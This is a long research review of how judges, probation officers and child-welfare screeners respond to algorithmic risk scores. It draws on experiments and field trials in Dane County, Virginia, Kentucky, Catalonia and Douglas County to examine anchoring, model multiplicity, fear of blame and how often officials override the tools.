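Staff who rarely learn how cases turn out need some other way to judge a tool. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people rely partly on how often a model agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. This can mislead them when the population changes. A judge might come to trust a tool because it matches her view of middle-aged defendants with long records, and then trust its score for a teenager.

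Warning people that a case is possibly unlike the model's data might help. In an online study of health apps, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that participants were less willing to act on a prediction when it came with a low confidence score signalling this possibility. But Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that people's willingness to follow a model generally depended more on its stated accuracy and the accuracy they had observed than on its confidence. A probation officer who has read that a tool is highly accurate may therefore discount a notice that a client is unusual.

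### Equally good models that disagree

Even if the population stays the same, the data may be too limited to determine one person's score reliably. RisCanvi's current training data cover roughly 1,000 releases. Women made up 655 of the 17,542 releases in the researchers' new dataset, and at that rate the current training data would include fewer than 40 women. If about half of them returned to prison, chance alone could make the measured rate for women 16 percentage points too high or too low.

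Models can fill such gaps in different ways. Suppose one model gives a lot of weight to a young age at first offence and another to drug problems, and each is right for 70 people in 100. The first would rate a man who began offending at 14 but has never used drugs as high risk, and the second would rate him as low risk. Neither model has a bug, and an audit of overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

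Disagreement between models could in principle affect almost everyone. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Three models that are each wrong about a third of people always agree if they are wrong about the same people. If they have the same accuracy but are each wrong about a different third, every person has one model against the other two, and a randomly chosen pair agrees only a third of the time.

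The RisCanvi study measured where real models fall between these extremes. The researchers built 78 scoring models from the tool's own inputs, each with a training error within about one percentage point of the best model they had found. If 78 models were each wrong about 35 percent of people, with their mistakes spread as evenly as possible, two randomly chosen models would agree about a person 54 percent of the time. In the researchers' test on people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91 percent of the time, and nearly 70 percent of people got the same prediction from all 78.

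This is milder than the theory allows and milder than earlier studies of the COMPAS data reported. The 78 models weighted the same inputs quite differently but tended to be wrong about the same people. The researchers think their own requirements may have helped, since they accepted only models that had similar error rates across groups and never raised a person's score for making progress in rehabilitation. They also studied only simple scoring rules and had far more data than RisCanvi's developers. A tool built from 1,000 releases might be less stable, but they did not test that.

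For about 30 percent of people, or some 560 of those released in 2019, at least one model's prediction differed from the others. Most of these people were close to the threshold between the two predictions. A prison psychologist sees only the result from the model the prison uses, so she can't tell whether 78 models would classify a man the same way or whether an equally defensible model would have given him a different result.

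One possible response is to show the decision-maker advice from several models. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave online participants advice from one, three or five models, each right in about 70 percent of cases but differing on individuals. Participants predicted reoffending from COMPAS records in one task, and the other two tasks concerned income and dating. Across the three tasks, participants made more accurate decisions with a small panel than with a single model, but larger panels brought no further gain. Participants relied too much on the models when they all agreed. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to go along with the others, while wide disagreement confused people.

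Agreement among models could mislead someone reviewing a tool like RisCanvi. The simple rules in the Catalan study were right only about 65 percent of the time on average, so models can give the same result for a man and all be wrong. A reviewer might mistake 78 matching results for 78 separate confirmations, even though the models all rely on the same records and share the same gaps.

The Catalan researchers suggest resolving disagreements in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest score from any of the models. Among 1,000 people released at the 2019 base rate, their ordinary scoring rules would wrongly flag about 305 people and miss about 49 who return to prison. The lowest-score policy would wrongly flag about 197 and miss about 90. That is 108 fewer people wrongly flagged and 41 more missed returns. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a flag leads to, and can't be judged from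 the data.

### Evidence from justice and child-welfare tasks

Of the four problems, population shift has the most direct experimental evidence in criminal justice, because Liu and colleagues used real defendants' records and compared people who saw the model's predictions with people who did not. Model multiplicity has the next most direct evidence. The Catalan study measured it on real prisoners but did not test users. Tsuchiya and Baba did test users, on a mix of tasks that included reoffending.

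The arithmetic of base rates applies to any yes-or-no flag, but the evidence cited here that people neglect it comes from medicine, and the class-imbalance experiment also used diseases. All of these experiments on scores and advice relied on members of the public, and none used reports of child maltreatment. Hotline screeners know more about families than crowdworkers know about defendants, which might help them notice an unusual case. That knowledge would help them less in noticing a changed base rate, because they can't detect the change from any single case.

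## Why a person gives way to a wrong score

A judge or screener may accept a wrong score even when she has enough information to reject it. She may adjust too little from the score, or trust the tool more than herself. She may have no time to check, or work for an agency that makes disagreeing risky or a lot of work. Each cause leaves her more exposed to some faults in the data than to others.

### The usual experiment

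Most of the controlled evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 of its workers to assess felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance, in steps of 10 percentage points, that each would miss a hearing or be arrested again. One group also saw a model's predictions. Everyone earned $2, plus up to $2 more for accurate estimates. Participants who saw the predictions were still less accurate than the model.

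This design can show how a number changes someone's estimate, but it leaves out most of a judge's working conditions. The profiles contained the model's five inputs plus the defendant's race and gender, so participants had no lawyer's argument or witness to set against the prediction. They had no supervisor either, and nobody would blame them if a defendant they rated as safe committed a crime.

Participants' attention also varies. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, a similar experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed a check of whether they were reading the text. The researchers kept the answers of 531 people, who spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment.

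In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) defend using lay participants partly on the grounds that judges show many of the same biases. That is a fair argument for studying anchoring this way but a weak one for studying blame, which depends on having a reputation or a job to lose.

### Anchoring on the number

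Someone who anchors on a score first asks whether it could be right and then moves away from it, usually not far enough. Researchers tested this in an online study using the cases of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. They lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the scale. Participants then gave their own scores, which averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The displayed scores differed by at most six points between the groups, so at least a third of that difference carried over into participants' own scores.

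The same researchers had found no benefit from unaltered scores. Among 225 participants, those who saw no score predicted reoffending correctly 54.2 percent of the time, and those who saw the real COMPAS score did so 51.0 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The similar accuracy does not show that people ignored the scores.

Moving towards a score isn't always a bias, since participants could reasonably assume that COMPAS carried some information. But even a roll of the dice, which carries no information about a case, can influence a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006) among the evidence of anchoring in court decisions. In it, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight.

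If a number influences people more when they see it first, asking for their own estimate beforehand should protect them. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton tested this using records of offenders in Pennsylvania. Each participant judged 14 cases without a model, then 25 with one. About half the participants saw the model's estimate together with the profile. The others first gave their own estimate of the chance of rearrest, then saw the model's and could revise theirs.

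| | Saw the model's estimate at once | Judged first, then revised |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the model's estimate | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Yes-or-no prediction differed from the model's | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Yes-or-no prediction was correct | 57.4% | 57.6% |

People who recorded their own estimate before seeing the score gave final estimates closer to the model's, which surprised the researchers. They note that Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had found that people predicted more accurately after recording a first estimate. There is good evidence that scores influence people's estimates, but mixed evidence that it matters whether people make their own estimate first.

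In the Pennsylvania experiment, people who made their own estimate before seeing the model's moved an average of 37 percent of the way toward the model's, excluding cases where the two estimates were within five points of each other. At that rate, an officer who thinks a man's risk is 20 percent and then sees an inflated score of 43 percent would settle on about 28.5 percent.

Yet participants changed their yes-or-no prediction in only 10 percent of cases. That is close to the 7 percent in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who showed people a yes-or-no prediction instead of a percentage. A person's risk estimate can change a lot without changing their yes-or-no answer, and people don't all switch answers at the same estimate. The Pennsylvania participants predicted rearrest for about a quarter of the offenders whose risk they had put below 50 percent. An experiment that records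 only yes-or-no answers can therefore miss much of a score's influence.

Anchoring should pull a person's judgment toward a score that is too low as easily as toward one that is too high. It probably does the most harm when a fault shifts many scores by a believable amount, as OxRec's swapped formulas did, because people then have no reason to discard them.

### Trust in the tool's accuracy

People have a sensible reason to follow a tool they disagree with if they think it is more accurate than they are. But they seem to be poor judges of both their own accuracy and the tool's. In Green and Chen's experiment in *Disparate Interactions*, more confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

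Stated trust in a model is also a poor guide to whether people follow it. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton told participants that their model was well calibrated and showed them a plot as evidence. More than three-quarters said they trusted the model. If they had predicted rearrest whenever its estimate was above 50 percent, they would have been right about two-thirds of the time, but they were right in fewer than 58 percent of cases.

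Professionals may be harder to persuade than the public. Green and Chen cite research in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people did. But an employer can promote trust in the scores in ways an online experiment doesn't, as the Dutch probation podcast did when it compared officers' own judgment to a coin toss.

Trust in a tool is most dangerous when a fault affects only some cases, because people base that trust on the tool's average accuracy, which can stay high even when those cases are scored wrongly. Trust also makes people less likely to notice that a tool was built to predict a poor proxy. If it predicts rearrest well, that will reassure people who care about reoffending, even though the two are not the same.

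### Scores that fit a stereotype

People may not trust all of a tool's scores equally. Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's stereotypes and resisting advice that doesn't. A person who does this accepts a score without checking it when it matches what she already expects of a group, because it seems plausible, but looks for a reason to depart from a score that contradicts her expectation.

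Green and Chen's 2019 results fit this account. When the model suggested a higher risk than participants would have estimated alone, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants than for White ones. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to set the risk above the model's estimate when the defendant was Black. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Their model, unlike Green and Chen's, used race as an input, but neither experiment shows whether that explains the different results.

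In an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. According to Green and Chen, judges who saw a risk assessment were more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The judges may have followed the score selectively, or they may have believed that poverty made the same score more worrying.

If selective adherence is real, reviewers will be least likely to reject wrong scores that match their stereotypes about a group. A tool trained on drug arrests may overstate Black defendants' risk, and a judge who already expects them to reoffend more often will see nothing odd in the scores.

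### More weight on risk

A score can change a decision even when it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. A judge has to weigh the danger of releasing a defendant against the harm of jailing him before trial. If she sees a number for the danger but not for the harm, she may give the danger more weight.

Green and Chen (2021) tested this with 2,140 people, who considered either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home-improvement loans. Some participants estimated risk and others made decisions, and some in each group saw a model's prediction. The researchers separated the two tasks because asking decision-makers about risk would have drawn their attention to it. They used the average risk estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed.

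In the bail task, the predictions lowered perceived risk slightly, from 40.6 to 38.9 percent on average, and detention fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent. But decisions also depended more on perceived risk when participants saw a prediction. On the researchers' fitted curves, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent had about a 28 percent chance of detention without a prediction and 22 percent with one. At a perceived risk of 60 percent, the chance rose from about 70 to 79 percent. An error that raised perceived risk from 30 to 60 percent would add about 57 percentage points to the chance of detention when participants saw a prediction, compared with 42 when they did not.

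In the loan experiment, the predictions lowered perceived risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet participants rejected about as many applications as they did without them (23.1 percent, compared with 22.1). When participants perceived a 30 percent risk, they rejected 18.8 percent of applicants if they saw predictions and 8.7 percent if they didn't. Those who saw the predictions seemed unaware that they were giving risk more weight, and even expressed less support for basing decisions on it.

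The method may partly explain the bail result. People probably disagree more about a defendant's risk when they see no prediction. The average estimate then reflects each decision-maker's belief less accurately, which makes the measured link between belief and decision weaker than the real one. Showing the prediction would strengthen the measured link even if nobody weighed risk differently. Green and Chen reject a related explanation, that the model only made people surer of their estimates. Disagreement among participants can't easily explain the loan result, because people judging loans thought the risk was much lower and still rejected as many applicants.

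This mechanism makes a score that predicts the wrong outcome more harmful, because people give extra weight to whatever the label measures, such as rearrest, and less to considerations that no database records.

### Workload and time pressure

When other calls are waiting and a score looks plausible, a screener may not read the file to check it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on automation, but much of the research on automation bias concerns pilots and machine operators.

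The online experiments provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure. In the Pennsylvania study, correct answers took a median of 12.4 seconds and incorrect ones 11.9, and dropping the fastest answers didn't reveal any anchoring. But the participants chose their own pace and read profiles only a paragraph long, so they didn't face the pressure of a screener who has ten minutes for records that would take an hour to read.

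Busy people also have shortcuts other than the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 percent of participants. In an older study by Ebbesen and Konecni, judges setting bail appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A hurried judge might therefore decide less carefully without deferring to the tool, because she follows the prosecutor and never looks at the score.

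A heavy workload matters most for errors that the case file would expose, such as Allegheny's false zeros, because it leaves workers no time to check the file, the step that protected families there. More time would do little to protect against a miscalibrated score or a poor label.

### Fear of blame

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10 percent chance of committing a serious crime if she releases him. Let p be that chance, C the criticism she expects if it happens, and K what it costs her to detain someone who may be harmless. If she considered only her own interests, she would detain him when

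p × C > K

A high score raises C, because a journalist could report that she ignored a warning. Suppose she thinks his risk is 10 percent, and K is 3 in arbitrary units. If C is 20, the expected criticism is 2, which is less than K, so she releases him. If the score raises C to 50, the expected criticism is 5, which is more than K, so she detains him, although she still thinks his risk is 10 percent and the score is wrong.

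Detention also hides the mistake, because nobody will learn that the man would have stayed out of trouble if released. She hears no complaint, and the agency gets no evidence that the score was too high. Both effects make her more likely to follow a score that is wrongly high than one that is wrongly low.

A recommendation to release can in turn reduce C, because the judge can say that she followed official advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports evidence consistent with this from Kentucky bail decisions between 2011 and 2013. Judges received lenient recommendations in some cases but not in others, while the risk predictions they saw stayed the same. In marginal cases, the lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

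Albright suggests that the advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes. It may also have influenced them by showing them what the court system wanted, or by saving them the trouble of turning a prediction into a decision. If liability is the reason, the wish to avoid blame can lead judges to follow a wrong low score as well as a wrong high one, provided that the low score comes with advice to be lenient. That protection from blame seems to have limits, since Green and Chen note that American judges disproportionately override recommendations to release.

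A tool may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. Green and Chen cite the idea of a "moral buffer", a distance that automation puts between people and the effects of their decisions. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a study of pretrial hearings, Esthappan (2025) raises the related possibility that the tools lend legitimacy to officials who make decisions with serious consequences.

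Accountability can also reduce automation bias, as it did in a study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who consider this important for elected judges. The effect may depend on what people have to answer for. A judge has a motive to examine the score if she must explain her reasoning, but to stay close to it if she expects criticism only after a bad outcome.

Blame is likely to increase the harm from any fault that inflates scores, such as training data with too many people who reoffended. A low threshold for the "high risk" category would have a similar effect, because it puts an official warning on more files.

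### Rules that make disagreement costly

An agency can make overriding a score more work than accepting it. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to close some high-scoring reports. Pennsylvania judges, who use sentencing guidelines based on the offence and the criminal record, must give written reasons for a sentence outside the recommended range.

The extra work of getting an override approved has little effect on a screener who is sure that the recommendation is wrong. When the arguments seem nearly equal, though, she may choose the option that needs no approval. This can be useful if the tool is usually right, because it discourages overrides on a whim. But a screener's suspicion that a score is wrong may also start as a vague doubt, and she may drop it if she has to defend it to a supervisor right away.

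The effect of such rules is hard to measure. Allegheny screeners closed about a third of the reports that carried the mandatory label, so the rule clearly didn't prevent disagreement. The rule's effect also can't be isolated from the acceptance rate for these reports, because they usually had high scores as well. Albright's comparison avoids that problem because the predictions stayed the same, but it measures the effect of a recommendation rather than the effort of departing from one.

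Rules like these turn small errors near a threshold into large differences in procedure. In Allegheny, an error that raised a placement score from 17 to 18 was enough to require a supervisor's approval. The rule was also one-sided, because a screener had to argue for closing a report with a wrongly high score but could close one with a wrongly low score without anyone's agreement.

### Loss of practice

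People who always see a score make fewer estimates of their own. Over the years they may get worse at estimating risk, or less confident, and so find it harder to disagree with the tool. Staff who join once the tool is in use may never learn to judge risk without it.

Loss of professional skill is the least tested of the mechanisms. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments finished in about 20 minutes on average, far too short a time to lose a skill. The experiment by von Felten and colleagues comes closer to testing it, because people's first judgments drifted towards the diagnosis that an unbalanced model favoured. But those participants had no medical expertise to lose and were instead picking up a false expectation.

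Some evidence from courts goes against the idea that judges who use a tool lose the ability to decide without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that its recommendations influenced judges less over time. If judges had been losing that ability, the tool's influence should have grown. But they may have been losing confidence in the tool, which could hide some loss of skill.

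Loss of practice would do most harm when a tool goes out of date slowly. Staff who remember how cases turned out before the tool arrived might notice that its scores have become too high, but newer colleagues would have learned from those scores what a normal risk is, so their own first estimates would also be too high. A researcher who compared their first and final judgments would find no deference, because they would agree with the wrong scores from the start.

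## How often judges and caseworkers follow scores

Dutch probation officers agreed with OxRec in 78 percent of cases, but that figure doesn't show how often they deferred to it. To measure a tool's influence, researchers need similar cases in which the decision-maker did not see the score.

### The trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores in real court decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the defendant's PSA scores in every new criminal case. The judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on only if the case number ended in an even digit. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers added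 facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

The tool recommended either a signature bond, which releases a person on a written promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people from the trial's first 12 months, each followed for a year.

At first sight the printout made no difference. Judges granted 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without it and 705 in the 948 cases with it. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, and their counts give these percentages:

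| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond when the tool recommended one | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |

Judges who saw the tool's recommendations were more likely to follow them, both when it recommended signature bonds and when it recommended cash bail, so the increases in each cancelled out. Overall agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. The trial's table shows that judges agreed with 70 percent of the recommendations they had not seen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review instead gives 70 percent as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had received.

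Without the printout, judges disagreed with the tool in about 30 percent of cases. If every decision that the printout changed moved towards the tool, it led judges to follow the tool in roughly 20 percent of those disagreements. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from about 6 to 32 percent. So judges sometimes deferred to the tool, but in most disagreements they kept their own view.

The trial may understate the tool's influence, because the same judge saw the printout in some cases and not in others. If the printouts gradually changed her idea of which defendants were risky, her decisions without them would also have matched the tool more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen. To make the assumption more plausible, they used only each person's first arrest in the study period, and they cite evidence consistent with it.

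### Whether the advice reduced mistakes

Counting mistakes is harder than counting agreement, because nobody knows what people who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment offers a way round this. The figures below come from Imai and colleagues' counts:

| Per 100 cases | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
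| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

Both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. With the printout, judges gave signature bonds to 0.7 more of these people per 100 cases, so they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 0.7 fewer. They also gave signature bonds to 1.1 fewer people per 100 cases who went on to commit a new crime. In total, they made about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, but chance alone could move that figure by about 7 in either direction.

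In a 2025 paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this method and found no significant change in either kind of mistake. They present the result as an illustration of the method because the full data weren't yet available. The result also comes from a single county, and cash bail isn't the same as detention, because some people pay and go home.

### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

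In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, if the score was low. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended range. Judges could ignore these recommendations.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-offs. These defendants are much alike, but the guidelines recommend different sentences for them, so any jump in actual sentences at the cut-off probably comes from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders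 just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were 34 percent longer.

These jumps also show roughly what a small scoring error could do. If clerks' mistakes moved 100 nonviolent offenders from just under the cut-off to just over it and the judges didn't notice, about six more of them would go to jail or prison.

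Judges still overrode the tool often, and fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion were diverted. Stevenson and Doleac take the decline in the tool's influence over the years as a sign that judges did not find it useful. They found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and the published version of their study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

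Pennsylvania's judges seem to have gone further, overwhelmingly ignoring the state's sentencing tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials, and officials called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Interviews are a weaker test of influence than Virginia's cut-offs because people don't always know what has swayed them, as Green and Chen's loan experiment suggested. That problem doesn't apply to judges who never open the report, because they don't see the score.

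### Recommendations that protect the judge

Albright found that lenient decisions rose 30 to 40 percent in Kentucky, which looks like a much larger effect. Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high predicted risk, before and after June 2011, when a new policy began advising judges against money bail for those below the line.

Albright's Kentucky estimate isn't comparable with the 5.6 points in Dane County. It is a relative change and applies to defendants near a cut-off, where a judge is likely to be undecided. The Dane County figure covers all defendants, including many whom any judge would have released.

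Sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia provides some support for Albright's suggestion that lenient advice shields judges from blame. The state designed the risk assessment for this group so that it could only lengthen recommended sentences, yet incarceration and sentence lengths fell after its introduction. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have. A low score gave judges a second opinion they could cite to defend a lenient sentence.

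Stevenson and Doleac treat the idea that scores shield judges from blame as a hypothesis. The scores might instead have persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than the judges had thought, although this is harder to believe because the tool ranked offenders without stating how many reoffend. Neither the Kentucky nor the Virginia study measured fear of blame directly. Researchers could test for it by checking whether lenient advice affects judges who are about to face an election more than judges who are about to retire.

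Albright found that judges in Kentucky departed from lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same predicted risk.

### Caseworkers in Douglas County

Child-welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discuss each report of suspected maltreatment and decide whether to investigate. The county introduced a tool that scores, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of entering care within 24 months, and randomly gave some teams access to it. Its developers had trained the model on records from the Denver area that excluded Douglas County.

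For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They went through the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the risk score opened it only after this discussion.

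When the score matched the team's view, the members noted this and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues did not observe anyone questioning such a score. A wrong score would probably have gone unnoticed if the team had made the same mistake.

The teams mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team that was unsure about a report did not find an 8 helpful. The teams seem to have misread the scale, because an 8 was a low-risk result. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of entering care, compared with 35 percent for children with a 20. The screen showed these percentages next to the score, but in the recorded meetings the caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

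When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. Some of their reasons were sound. The tool did not use the new allegation, so it could not account for a child's fresh injury or a parent's recent relapse. In other cases, the team knew that a social worker was already helping the family. But caseworkers had little training in how the model worked, and some of their beliefs about it were false. Several expected a parent's criminal record to produce a high score, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records. A caseworker who dismissed a high score because of an old conviction would have been correcting for something that had not affected the score.

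A high score changed only two decisions, and both times the team had planned to close the report. In the first, the caseworkers were unsure how a child had gotten some cuts, and a score of 16 led one of them to argue that they should take the uncertainty seriously. The second involved alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

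Two changes in 207 reports would be a rate of about 1 percent, but that rate understates the tool's influence because only some of the teams could see a score. It also includes reports on which the team already agreed with the score, and Eiermann and colleagues don't say how many of those there were.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores. They found no significant association, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Their estimate is compatible with a report that scores ten points higher having anywhere from well under half to 1.8 times the odds of being investigated.

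The study is also limited because its recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, in one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. The county has since updated the tool. The county's procedure made deference less likely than it would be for a single screener who opens the score first, because team members had already committed themselves by telling each other their views before anyone saw the score.

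Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) analysed the county's larger randomised trial. As Eiermann and colleagues summarise it, access to the score made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. This fits the two changed decisions in the transcripts. It also suggests that a wrongly high score would change more decisions than a wrongly low one, possibly because caseworkers fear missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit.

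Results from one county may not hold in another. Eiermann and colleagues cite several studies, including a field experiment in child protection by Grimon and Mills (2025), which found that risk-scoring tools can change how often agencies intervene or the racial disparities in who is affected.

### What the review of court studies could miss

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the court studies that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Besides the Dane County trial and the Virginia study, they draw on a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which found that the odds of incarceration after courts adopted a tool were 0.63 times the odds under the usual practice. The review calls this a small reduction, but if 50 people in 100 were incarcerated before, about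 39 would be afterward. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a risk tool often change other bail or sentencing practices at the same time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically. They mainly covered work in English from 2010 to 2025, most of it about American courts. That would leave out the Dutch inspectorate's 2026 report on OxRec, in which some probation officers described the tool as decisive in doubtful cases. They also focused on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, which excludes child welfare and police tools, such as VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence.

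Officials in these other settings may be under more pressure to accept a score than an American judge, who has high status and a tradition of independence. A high rate of agreement would not prove this, because officials might have agreed with most of the scores anyway. Suppose that officers in a police force keep the tool's score in 95 percent of cases. If they would have agreed with 93 percent of the scores on their own, they kept about 29 percent of the scores they disagreed with. If they would have agreed with only 70 percent, they kept about 83 percent of the scores they disagreed with.

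The studies in the review would also miss some of the harm from wrong scores in the courts they cover. The Dane County trial measured the effect of showing judges the PSA, and the Virginia study measured the effect of a recommendation, but neither identified scores that clerks or software had miscalculated. If a false court record both distorted the score and misled the judge, the studies would count no deference, because the judge would have made the same decision without the score.

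### What an average can hide

Judges in a few courts can defer heavily to scores even when the average effect is small. Suppose a state has ten courts of equal size. In nine of them, seeing the score changes 2 percent of decisions, and in the tenth it changes 40 percent. The average is 5.8 percent, close to the rise in agreement in Dane County, and anyone who saw only this figure in a statewide study would have no reason to inspect the tenth court.

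Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges differed in how much their sentences responded to the tool's low-risk recommendation. Among the judges who responded most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for White defendants after the tool arrived. There was no sign of such a change in the state as a whole. The relative increase occurred partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because these judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

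The effect can also differ between groups of defendants in the same court. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. These effects would partly cancel out in an average. The findings come from subgroups of the sample, and only about 400 of the 1,891 people were women, so they need confirmation from the full data.

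Screeners may also defer more to extreme scores than to others, as both of the changed decisions in Douglas County suggest. Suppose that screeners disagree with three in ten scores of 19 or 20 and follow the score in half of those cases, but never change their minds because of any other score. If one report in ten has a 19 or 20, the tool changes only 1.5 percent of all decisions, but 15 percent of decisions about the families with the highest scores. A fault that gave ordinary families top scores would then do much more damage than the average suggests.

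New staff might defer to scores more than experienced staff do, because they have seen fewer cases to compare a score with. Eiermann and colleagues mention that child-welfare caseworkers tend to stay in the job for a fairly short time and have a weaker position than parole judges. If first-year staff made a fifth of an agency's decisions, even strong deference among them would look mild in the agency's overall figures.

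To confirm that scores influence new workers more than experienced staff, an agency would have to withhold the score in some cases at random, as Dane County did, and compare how much seeing it changes each group's decisions. Finding that new workers' decisions are closer to the scores would not be enough. New workers may rely more on written records, which the software also uses, and their decisions would then be closer to the scores even if they never saw them.

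### Overriding often and overriding well

High override rates show that people don't accept every score, but a person can override often and still make more mistakes than the tool. Suppose a tool gives a judge 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and she overrides 30:

| | Picks at random | Catches most wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she overrides | 6 | 16 |
| Right recommendations she overrides | 24 | 14 |
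| Mistakes in her final decisions | 38 | 18 |

If she had followed every recommendation, she would have made 20 mistakes. Choosing at random which ones to override would have nearly doubled that number. If she had caught 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also rejected 14 right ones, she would have made 18 mistakes, only slightly fewer than the tool. To know whether overrides help, an agency needs to know how many wrong recommendations its staff override and how many right ones, and it can't get either number from the override rate alone.

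Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the court in Dane County had followed the tool every time, it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people than the judges did. They found no clear difference in the number of people who would have received a signature bond and then committed a new crime. The judges' decisions were therefore better for anyone who considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.8 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the data didn't show whether the judges or the tool did better.

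Much of this advantage may reflect the judges' general leniency. They granted signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases, while the tool recommended them in under two-thirds. A court could get some of the same benefit by making the recommendations less strict, because a judge can be lenient without recognising which recommendations are wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the tool recommended cash bail and cases in which it did not, and found no sign that seeing the advice had made judges better at choosing when to reject it.

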